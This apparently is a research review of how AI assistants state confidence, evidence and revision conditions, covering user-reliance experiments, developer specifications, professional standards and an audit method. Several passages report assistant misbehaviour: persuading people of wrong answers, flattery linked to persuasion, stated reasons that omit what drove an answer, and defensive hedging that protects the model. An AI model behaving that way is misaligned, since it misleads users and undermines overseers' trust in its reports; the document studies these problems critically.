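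The most direct way to measure reliance is to record a person's answer before and after the assistant's advice, and to count the changes separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose 100 people initially disagree with an assistant. The assistant is right in 50 of these cases, and 40 people switch to its answer. It is wrong in the other 50, and 35 people switch. Overall, 75% followed the advice, but they followed wrong advice almost as often (70%) as right advice (80%), so their trust had little to do with whether the assistant was right.

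In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, making it reliably right or reliably wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliably right model 67% of the time and the reliably wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The team treats the two models as equally persuasive in this case.

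People rarely find out whether most of the advice they get was correct. For example, a tomato plant may recover for reasons unrelated to the recommended fertiliser, or die despite a correct diagnosis. People therefore need something in the answer itself that helps them judge whether it is correct.

### Expressions of doubt

Many experiments skip the first answer, because participants couldn't answer the questions alone, and compare groups instead. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* to test how hedges affect users. They gave 404 crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a search assistant, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of those groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and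 impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but...").

| Group | Participants right when the assistant was right | Participants right when the assistant was wrong | Participants right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Assistant without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Assistant with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| Assistant with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

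The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the first two columns don't average exactly to the third. For the group without an assistant, the first two columns cover the same questions as for the other groups.

First-person hedges reduced the harm from wrong answers by almost half without making people reject right ones. Compared with an assistant that never hedged, first-person hedges produced a statistically reliable overall gain, but impersonal hedges did not. People with no assistant still did best, probably because 93% of them searched the web, compared with 19% of those whose assistant never hedged.

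The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check. Participants reported a web search for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of the others. They were also better at rejecting wrong answers that had no hedge, getting 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% for people whose assistant never hedged. The first-person hedges may therefore have made them warier of the assistant in general.

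Random hedges can make people less accurate when the assistant is right, and this is clearest for impersonal hedges. When an answer carried one, participants' accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0% if the assistant was wrong, but fell from 94.8% to 83.1% if it was right. The 11.7-point loss outweighs the 15.2-point gain once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time (15.2 ÷ (15.2 + 11.7) ≈ 0.57). If people still react this way, hedging every answer would make users of a fairly accurate assistant less accurate overall, so the hedges need to fall mainly on the doubtful answers.

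Answers without hedges convey little of a model's internal information about its own reliability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read a model's answer and explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with 301 participants in all. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

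The team then had the models write versions worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. To estimate the effect of an honest assistant, the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

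However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in the matched cases. Most participants didn't know the subjects. When their answer differed from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one, so its value depends on what the user can do next, such as searching, asking an expert or waiting.

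### More detail, less checking

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether it is better to show exactly which parts of an answer are uncertain. The study had 192 participants and eight hard medical questions, half of which the assistant answered wrongly. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram of the supporting and opposing claims with a percentage on each, or the text with doubtful words shaded red.

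Shading individual words raised agreement with the assistant from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the team found no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened a link for 32% of the answers and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those who saw no uncertainty information. Some may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Showing uncertainty information did not improve accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

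The experiment can't establish that level of detail alone caused the differences, because the shading came from token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used percentages that the model stated about itself. But it is good evidence that a display meant to encourage caution can make people less cautious.

A much larger trial found only small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came either with an indicator of its confidence or sources, such as a label or a percentage, or without one. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but the differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Labelling a wrong answer as low-confidence apparently didn't make the chatbot seem more trustworthy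 once people knew the answer was wrong. The trial measured only impressions, so it doesn't show whether the indicators would have changed what people did.

### Words or numbers

People broadly agree on which hedges are stronger, but much less on how strong each one is. *Relying on the Unreliable*, which found that raters were biased against uncertainty, also measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by a given phrase. The share was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". "I'm pretty sure it's" got 52%, and "I'm fairly sure it's" got 68%, the same as "I would answer it's", which contains no expression of confidence. All the published shares are multiples of 4%, so about 25 people probably judged each phrase, and small differences between phrases mean little.

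People vary a great deal in how much confidence they read into a hedged sentence. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four leading models write hedged answers and collected five confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, for each of 10,000 sentences. They discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average that careful raters gave at the same intended level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences kept the three ratings that the team required.

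Some of the discarded ratings were clearly careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. But a filter this narrow would remove about a third of the ratings even if everyone were careful and the ratings followed a bell curve. So it also removes real disagreement, and the remaining sentences make people seem to agree more than they do.

Models also use some phrases differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used studies going back to 1967 to compile the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, such as 50% for "toss-up" and 99% for "definite". Models use words such as "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people do. A reader who takes "possible" in its usual sense will therefore doubt the model's answer more than the model's usage warrants.

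Duan and colleagues used the confidence that people read into each phrase to predict whether answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 were right. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight tests, but on one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-4o tended to sound more confident when it was wrong. Values learned from how often a model was right when it used each phrase predicted correctness better. A developer could use these values to replace a model's phrases with ones that people read as intended, but Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a phrase also shifts from task to task.

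People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought 85% confidence meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

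Numbers therefore seem better for anyone who will compare or act on the exact level of confidence, provided the assistant says what the number refers to. "About 7 in 10 diagnoses like this one turn out to be right" is harder to misread than "Confidence: 70%". Words are adequate for a rough warning, and a few phrases with clearly different meanings are probably enough, because readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues reliably distinguished "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure".

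### Explanations and sources

Explanations make people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together. Each of 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from an assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy across right and wrong advice.

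| Shown with Theta's answer | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When participants saw only Theta's answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what participants already believed. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. It also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

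Unlike explanations, sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people answered correctly only 37% of the time even if they opened one, and 24% of the time if they didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

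The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but citations in practice sometimes are not. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the claim.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people problems that they could follow but mostly not solve, taken from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 people, and half of the answers they saw were wrong.

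| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but each acceptance rate is based on roughly 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Arguments on both sides look best for catching errors, though that result also needs a larger trial.

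*Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, which has the larger sample, likewise reports that an argument for a wrong answer makes people somewhat more likely to believe that answer. Jones and colleagues also found that models were about as good at arguing for false answers as for true ones. True answers had an advantage only when participants were very confident at the start.

People also misjudge which explanations are informative. Participants in the exam experiment said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the full reasoning texts. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the AI had answered. If users prefer a fluent justification to the actual reasoning, developers can't use their ratings to tell whether an AI's stated reasons are the ones it used.

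### When a reason is cheap to check

An explanation helps most when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can see that this is about half without knowing any geography. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, however, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

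A pilot study in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people caught two kinds of error. Its 21 participants each read recommendations for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds. One recommendation broke a requirement stated in the instructions, which a reader could notice by comparing two short texts. Another misreported a fact, which a reader could discover only by opening a source. Six participants caught the broken requirement and one caught the false fact.

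Finding the mistake in a physics solution can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues describe a participant who reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of the medical questions right. Encouraging people to think critically has limited value if they can't judge what they find.

Checking also has to be worth the effort. Suppose a wrong diagnosis would cost the gardener $20 in useless fertiliser and lost tomatoes, and checking would always reveal a mistake. If the assistant is right 70% of the time when it says "70%", checking is worth up to 0.3 × $20 = $6 of the gardener's time and money. At 95%, it is worth only $1. People can therefore use stated confidence to decide whether to check, and a good stated basis can make checking easier. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed described confidence similarly,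 as a guide to "how much research I should put in myself".

### Revision conditions

None of these experiments told users what would change the assistant's mind, so they provide no direct evidence of how people respond to that information. The arguments for and against in the exam experiment come closest, because an argument against an answer describes a way the answer could be wrong. *Confirmation bias (2025)* offers some support for presenting both sides. When a model's guess was wrong, people who had seen arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than those who hadn't, although this result came from an exploratory analysis.

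In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, 16 people could question ChatGPT after it answered, for example by asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their own answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Offering counterarguments on request may rarely change people's answers, but the sample is small and participants could choose other prompts.

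A revision condition might work better than a general counterargument because it names something to look for. If the assistant says, "If you find brown spots with rings in them, I'd suspect a fungus," the gardener can check in a minute. But a gardener who finds no spots might treat the nitrogen diagnosis as proven, although other causes remain possible. An experiment could add such conditions to half of an assistant's answers and record whether people look for the named evidence, and whether they change their minds by a suitable amount when they do or don't find it.

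### Do people prefer confident answers?

People want to know how confident an assistant is, but may like it less when it admits doubt. In the 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, first-person hedges did the most to prevent errors but also lowered willingness to use the assistant, from 3.25 out of 5 with no hedges to 2.91. With impersonal hedges, willingness was 3.36, not reliably different from no hedges. Participants' beliefs about the assistant's competence and honesty did not change, so they may have found it less useful rather than less trustworthy. The assistant also hedged half of its answers, which would annoy many users even if the hedges were honest.

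Interviewees in the study by Warren and colleagues considered a confident wrong answer much worse than an unsure right one. One said he would probably stop using AI after a confident wrong answer, but he was imagining an error he had discovered. Users who never discover an error have no reason to object to the assistant's confidence.

People can also be more satisfied with an assistant while checking its advice less. In their main experiment, with 180 participants, Zheng and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with an assistant that first asked about their preferences. These participants also spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including flawed ones. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. A developer who judges an assistant only by user ratings may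 therefore reward it for discouraging checks that its users need.

### From short experiments to everyday use

Most of these experiments lasted about 15 to 25 minutes and used paid volunteers and questions that someone else had chosen. A mistake cost participants at most a small bonus. Someone asking about their own symptoms might check the answer more carefully, or might be more eager to believe a reassuring one. Most participants were in the United States, and people elsewhere may interpret hedges and confidence differently.

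The models are also old. Kim, Liao and colleagues used answers that Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and even Villavicencio and colleagues, writing in 2026, used GPT-4o mini. Explanations from current models are probably less likely to contain obvious contradictions, so people would lose one of the easiest ways to notice that an explanation is wrong.

Setting the assistant's accuracy at 50% gives researchers enough errors to study, but it also makes distrust a good strategy for users. With an assistant that is wrong once in 30 answers, a user who checks everything will mostly waste time, and a user who checks nothing will seldom notice any harm. Users might pay more attention to a rare hedge than to one on half the answers, or they might have stopped reading closely by the time it appears. Experiments at 50% accuracy can't show which would happen.

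There is little evidence on long-term use. Jones and colleagues followed people through only five conversations, and reliance on the models began high and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined real conversations instead, but such records mostly contain what users type next, not what they believe or decide. To learn whether people come to understand an assistant's "70%", researchers would have to follow the same users for months and find out which of the answers they acted on were right.

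## When should an assistant say these things without being asked?

A gardener who doesn't ask how sure the assistant is will learn only what it volunteers. Developers therefore have to decide when an assistant should say, without being asked, how confident it is in a belief, what the belief is based on, or what would lead it to revise the belief. OpenAI and Anthropic both give some guidance on this in their published documents about how they want their models to behave.

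### What developers ask for

The rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is that an assistant should express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The word "should" covers users who would go ahead anyway but ought to reconsider. The warning should be more explicit when the assistant is less certain or a wrong answer could do more harm. The assistant should normally use phrases such as "I think", and give percentages only when a user or developer asks for them. This default suits casual questions better than decisions that depend on the exact level of confidence, because readers disagree about what such phrases mean.

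In OpenAI's examples, needless hedging is also a fault. In one pair, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a code that a program computes from the text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can have memorised it, and ideally the model gives it without hedging. Adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. For "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes the hash. A model may answer that 100 to 150 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but giving an exact figure such as 127 counts as overconfidence.

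OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't settle when to hedge, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. If a developer scored the five outcomes 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −2, a hedged answer would beat no answer when the chance of being right is above 42%, and a confident answer would beat a hedged one above 83%. If a confident wrong answer scored −1 instead, the second threshold would drop to 63%. The ranking also places a confident guess that happens to be right above an honestly hedged answer, so it can encourage accurate confidence only if the penalty for confident errors is large enough.

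OpenAI replaced that edition on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values. One is honesty, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Deciding whether to mention a 20% doubt is often a hard case.

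The new edition does require one kind of stated basis, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*: a model should answer fully and accurately when asked how it used context, such as its memories of earlier conversations. If the gardener mentioned the bag of fertiliser last month and now asks whether that affected the diagnosis, the model should answer truthfully. It may not be able to, because models often can't identify what influenced their answers. The gardener also has to think to ask.

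Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls for Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and for the reasoning it writes before an answer to reflect what really drives its behaviour. It rejects "hedge-everything" help. It says strict rules make most sense when errors are severe, judgement may be unreliable, or flexibility would invite manipulation.

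Neither company requires its assistant to make all three statements routinely. The revision condition gets the least attention. The closest thing to it in the 2025 Model Spec is a suggestion that the assistant can mention how more information would improve its answer.

### Professions with stricter rules

Some professions require all three statements, or something close to them. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for American intelligence analysis, requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their major judgements, describe the quality of their sources, and separate evidence from assumptions. Where appropriate, they must also name indicators that would alter a judgement, which are revision conditions. The directive assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%. It also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in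 the basis for the estimate. An analyst might think a coup unlikely but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on a single source.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, also rates confidence separately from likelihood. It bases its confidence in a finding on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. When it can quantify the likelihood, it uses a fixed list of phrases, in which "likely" means at least a 66% chance. A 60% chance, which an intelligence report would call "likely", is too low for that term in a climate report.

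In medicine, reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence for a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and reviewers lower the rating for listed reasons, such as inconsistent results or too few patients. Readers therefore get the basis along with the rating. Under GRADE's original definitions, a low rating also meant that further research was likely to change the estimate.

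The evidence that such rules help readers is stronger than the evidence that they improve the judgements themselves. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues found that people who read sentences from IPCC reports took the probability phrases to be less extreme than intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase reduced the problem. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues later rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from geopolitical forecasting tournaments to coarse categories like those used in intelligence reports. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters, so a scale of seven phrases can discard useful information.

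David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts in 2014 and found them well calibrated, though somewhat underconfident. Their study had no comparison group, so it can't show that stating probabilities made the analysts more accurate. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested a version of GRADE in 2016 by checking whether its ratings predicted which estimates would hold up as evidence accumulated. The ratings' discrimination was 0.56 to 0.58, barely better than chance. A profession can therefore follow a careful procedure for stating its confidence and still produce ratings that predict little.

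A 1980 laboratory experiment supports one part of these rules more directly. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people write down reasons for and against their answers before rating their confidence. Calibration improved, and the improvement came from the reasons against. Requiring an assistant to list possible objections may not have the same effect, since Damani and colleagues found that such an instruction barely improved the calibration of a model trained only for correctness.

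These professional rules apply to the main findings of a report, not to every sentence. Experts also have hours or months to write each report, and their readers expect to study it, whereas someone asking an assistant about a tomato plant expects an answer in seconds.

### What a statement is worth to the user

Suppose the gardener gains 10 by acting on a true diagnosis, loses 40 by acting on a false one, and neither gains nor loses by doing nothing. If the diagnosis has probability *p* of being true, the average value of acting is

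10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40

This is positive only when *p* is above 80%. In general, the threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain.

A gardener who was about to act avoids an expected loss of 5 by learning that the assistant's confidence is 70%. Learning that it is 95% changes nothing, because the gardener would have acted anyway. For a cautious gardener who was going to do nothing, learning that the confidence is 95% is worth 7.5, and learning that it is 70% is worth nothing. These figures assume that the assistant is well calibrated.

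A revision condition can add value even when the stated confidence is enough to decide what to do now. At 70% confidence, the gardener should do nothing, which is worth 0. But suppose the assistant adds that a soil test would probably raise its confidence to 90% (a 0.6 chance) but might lower it to 40% (a 0.4 chance). The gardener can run the test and act only if confidence rises to 90%, when acting is worth 5. The condition is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, minus the cost of the test.

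The value of stating the basis is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the user knows and the assistant doesn't. If the assistant bases its diagnosis on the oldest leaves yellowing first, a gardener who knows that the newest leaves yellowed first can reject the diagnosis, whatever probability the assistant gave it.

Unnecessary doubt also does harm. If a warning always stops the gardener from acting, a warning about a 70% diagnosis saves 5, but a warning about a 95% diagnosis loses 7.5. Warnings then do more good than harm only if more than 60% of them are about the 70% diagnoses.

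### The case for routine statements

People who need a warning may not know enough to ask for one. A gardener who has never heard of fungal leaf diseases has little reason to question the nitrogen diagnosis. A human adviser might hesitate if unsure, or mention having seen the problem many times. But an assistant can write as fluently when it is guessing as when it knows, and the user can't see which sources or patterns in its training led to the answer.

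An assistant's errors also spread further than one person's. A garden centre employee with a false belief about tomatoes can mislead that shop's customers, but an assistant with the same belief can mislead everyone who asks it. Two neighbours who both ask may then take their matching answers as confirmation. If the assistant attached a warning to its answer, everyone who asked would see it.

The same repetition makes checking cheaper per person. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that an AI-written note giving context for a social media post might cost 1 to 10 cents. That could be too expensive for one reader but would be trivial if thousands read the post. A developer could likewise check the evidence behind answers to common questions once and give the result to every user who asks.

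When an assistant states a belief, people can also check it later. Forethought proposes a tool that would collect and score public figures' past claims, and lists vague claims as one of the difficulties. Its best guess is that the tool should average over the plausible meanings. A claim needs less interpretation when the assistant says "70%" and names a soil test that would change its view. Occasional percentages make a poor record if the assistant chooses when to give them, because it may not give one on the questions where it does worst.

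### The case against

Volunteering these details makes answers longer. If an answer contains ten claims and the assistant adds 40 words to each about its confidence, its basis and what would change its mind, the answer grows by 400 words. Those words take more than a minute and a half to read, and the user may have wanted only one sentence. The extra text can also make it harder to notice the one doubt that matters, because it appears alongside nine minor ones.

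People may learn to ignore warnings they see often. In a 2006 review of studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a clinician who dismisses dozens of irrelevant alerts a day may also dismiss an important one. Similarly, someone who uses an assistant all day could start ignoring statements like "I'm about 90% sure."

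A rule may also teach the model to protect itself. Askell and colleagues give the example of training Claude to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might come to see itself as an entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Nobody has shown that requiring a caveat on every claim would have this effect, but the two rules are similar enough to take the possibility seriously.

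Defensive hedges are usually easy to recognise because they would fit any answer. "Plant problems can have many causes, so consider consulting an expert" is true whether the assistant is 30% or 99% sure, and it gives the gardener nothing to act on. Forethought suggests that tests of AI models should penalise hedging that hides a commitment and reward crisp summaries with traceable sources. Requiring assistants to state their confidence could help, provided that developers score the stated confidence rather than just check that it is there.

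The most serious objection is to requiring an assistant to state its basis every time. Explanations make people more likely to accept an answer even when it is wrong, and the reasons models give often leave out what decided the answer. Such a rule would therefore make wrong answers more persuasive, and a model with no access to its real reasons would have to give plausible ones instead.

This objection has much less force against stated confidence, which developers can train and score over thousands of answers, and less force against evidence that the user can inspect. The assistant can truthfully say, "The oldest leaves yellowed first, which is evidence of a nitrogen shortage," even if it doesn't know what led it to that diagnosis. Saying "I concluded this because the oldest leaves yellowed first" is riskier because it also makes a claim about how the assistant reached the diagnosis. A developer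 could routinely ask for evidence but allow claims about what led to a conclusion only when there is good reason to think the model can report this accurately.

### Four policies compared

A developer could have the assistant always make the three statements, or make them only when they would change a decision. The developer could also have the assistant give a brief statement, with more detail on request, or let each user choose a mode. The decision example gives a rough way to compare these policies.

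Suppose the gardener asks for 100 diagnoses. The assistant is well calibrated, and it is 95% sure of 80 of them and 70% sure of the other 20. If it never states its confidence, the gardener knows only that it is right 90% of the time, and so acts on every diagnosis and gains 500 in total. If it did state its confidence, the gardener would act on only the 80 more certain diagnoses and gain 600, with the extra 100 coming entirely from the warnings about the other 20.

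Now suppose we subtract 1 from the gardener's gain for the time and effort of reading a full set of statements, and 0.2 for reading a brief percentage. The table shows the gardener's total gain after these deductions. The last column is for a commercial grower who stands to gain or lose ten times as much on each diagnosis but has the same deductions for reading.

| Policy | Gardener | Commercial grower |
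|---|---|---|
| Never | 500 | 5,000 |
| Always, in full | 500 | 5,900 |
| Only when it would change the decision | 580 | 5,980 |
| The same, but the assistant wrongly assumes a threshold of 60% | 500 | 5,000 |
| Brief percentage, with detail opened for the 20 doubtful diagnoses | 560 | 5,960 |
| User-set mode, off for the gardener and on for the grower | 500 | 5,900 |

The costs are invented, and the table leaves out habituation, which would count most heavily against the "always" policy. It also includes only the value of stating the confidence, not the basis or revision condition. The order is still informative. Full statements every time give the gardener no net benefit but are clearly worthwhile for the grower.

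Speaking up only when it would change a decision comes closest to OpenAI's 2025 rule of thumb, and it has the best result if the assistant knows the user's threshold. Cornelißen describes an example of this from the 2026 edition, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. There the danger is obvious from the task. An assistant asked about yellow leaves usually doesn't know whether the plant is one of fifty or a prize specimen, and guessing the threshold wrong can eliminate the whole benefit. The assistant could ask, but a question also takes the user's time.

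This policy also lets users treat the absence of a warning as a sign of high confidence, provided the assistant reliably warns about every diagnosis below 80%. If it warns only sometimes, the absence of a warning is misleading. Current models may be better suited to this policy than to expressing fine degrees of doubt, since Liu and Cohan found that much of the information in models' wording came from whether they hedged at all.

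An assistant that gives a brief percentage doesn't have to guess the threshold, because each user can apply their own. The gardener sees "about 70% sure" and can open the basis and the revision condition if the decision matters. Forethought sketches a similar design for claims anywhere on the internet, in which tapping a claim would open a one-screen summary of why it seems reliable or contested, with links to the evidence. But many people won't tap, just as most participants in the experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues never opened a source. The brief part therefore has to include anything that could prevent serious harm, and the assistant should still volunteer a full warning when the stakes are clearly high.

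The detail also has to be ready when the user asks for it. If the assistant works out its reasons only after the user asks, it may invent a justification for the answer it has already given. Saving the sources and evidence it consulted while answering would make its later explanation easier to trust, though it wouldn't prove which of them influenced the answer.

A user-set mode lets the person reading the answers choose. In the "pedantic mode" that Forethought proposes, a model would avoid any individual statement that is false or misleading, even ambiguously. To test this, software would list every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model and compare each with sources. The model would lose points for any statement that could be read as false. This standard of precision doesn't require the three statements, but a developer could make the same setting turn them on.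 A pharmacist or a lawyer might leave it on all day. The people who would benefit most may never find the setting, so the default matters more than the mode.

A switch does have an advantage over leaving the assistant to infer what each person wants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes defaults that hints in the conversation can override from defaults, such as truthfulness, that only an explicit instruction can change. The 2025 Model Spec put expressing uncertainty in the first group. A model could therefore take a user's short, impatient messages as a reason to leave out its doubts, even though the user never chose this. The 2026 edition offers some protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. According to Cornelißen, it should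 also not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. Someone who says "just give me the answer" about a tomato plant should still get a warning when asking about the dose of a medicine the following week.

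## How can an outsider check that the statements are true?

Outsiders such as hospitals and regulators can do much of the checking by questioning the assistant and comparing its statements with its behavior, though some checks need access that only the developer can give. They need to check even if the developer has trained the assistant to state its confidence, the basis for its beliefs and what would change its mind, and has published rules about when it should.

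### An audit in six steps

The auditor starts by choosing questions like the ones people ask, ideally from users who have agreed to share theirs, because an assistant that is well calibrated on one mix of questions may be poorly calibrated on another. The correct answers should also date from after the model's training, because otherwise the model may have memorised them. This is easy to arrange for football results. The causes of yellow leaves on tomato plants don't change, so for those questions the auditor can use new cases, such as plants whose soil a laboratory tested last month. If the assistant can search the web, the answer key should stay unpublished until the audit is over.

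Next, the auditor collects answers using the same app and default settings as ordinary users. The auditor should record the ordinary answer first, then ask "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" in a copy of the conversation. Adding that request to every question would hide whether the assistant expresses doubt without being asked.

The third step is to score the stated confidence. The auditor splits long answers into separate claims, checks each against the key, and computes calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. The auditor should also compare the Brier score with the score the assistant would get by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, that baseline score is 0.16.

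The auditor tests the stated reasons by adding hints to questions or by editing the facts the assistant cited, and makes irrelevant edits for comparison. The hint test needs many questions because only answers that change are informative. If a hint changes 20% of the answers, 500 questions give 100 useful cases.

To check revision conditions, the auditor asks the assistant what evidence would change its view and by how much. The auditor then supplies that evidence in a copy of the conversation and checks whether the assistant's confidence changes as it predicted. Its confidence should hardly change when the user disagrees without giving evidence.

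Finally, the auditor repeats the audit after each model update, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Each audit should reuse some questions so that the results are comparable, and add new ones in case the old ones have leaked into training data.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers at about 85% confidence and 80 of them are right. The gap is 5 points, but another 100 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

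√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of answers. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so the 5-point gap proves little. With 400 answers the standard error falls to 2 points, and a 5-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Halving the error always takes four times as many answers.

| Accuracy | Standard error with 25 answers | With 100 answers | With 400 answers |
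|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 95% | 4.4 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 99% | 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |

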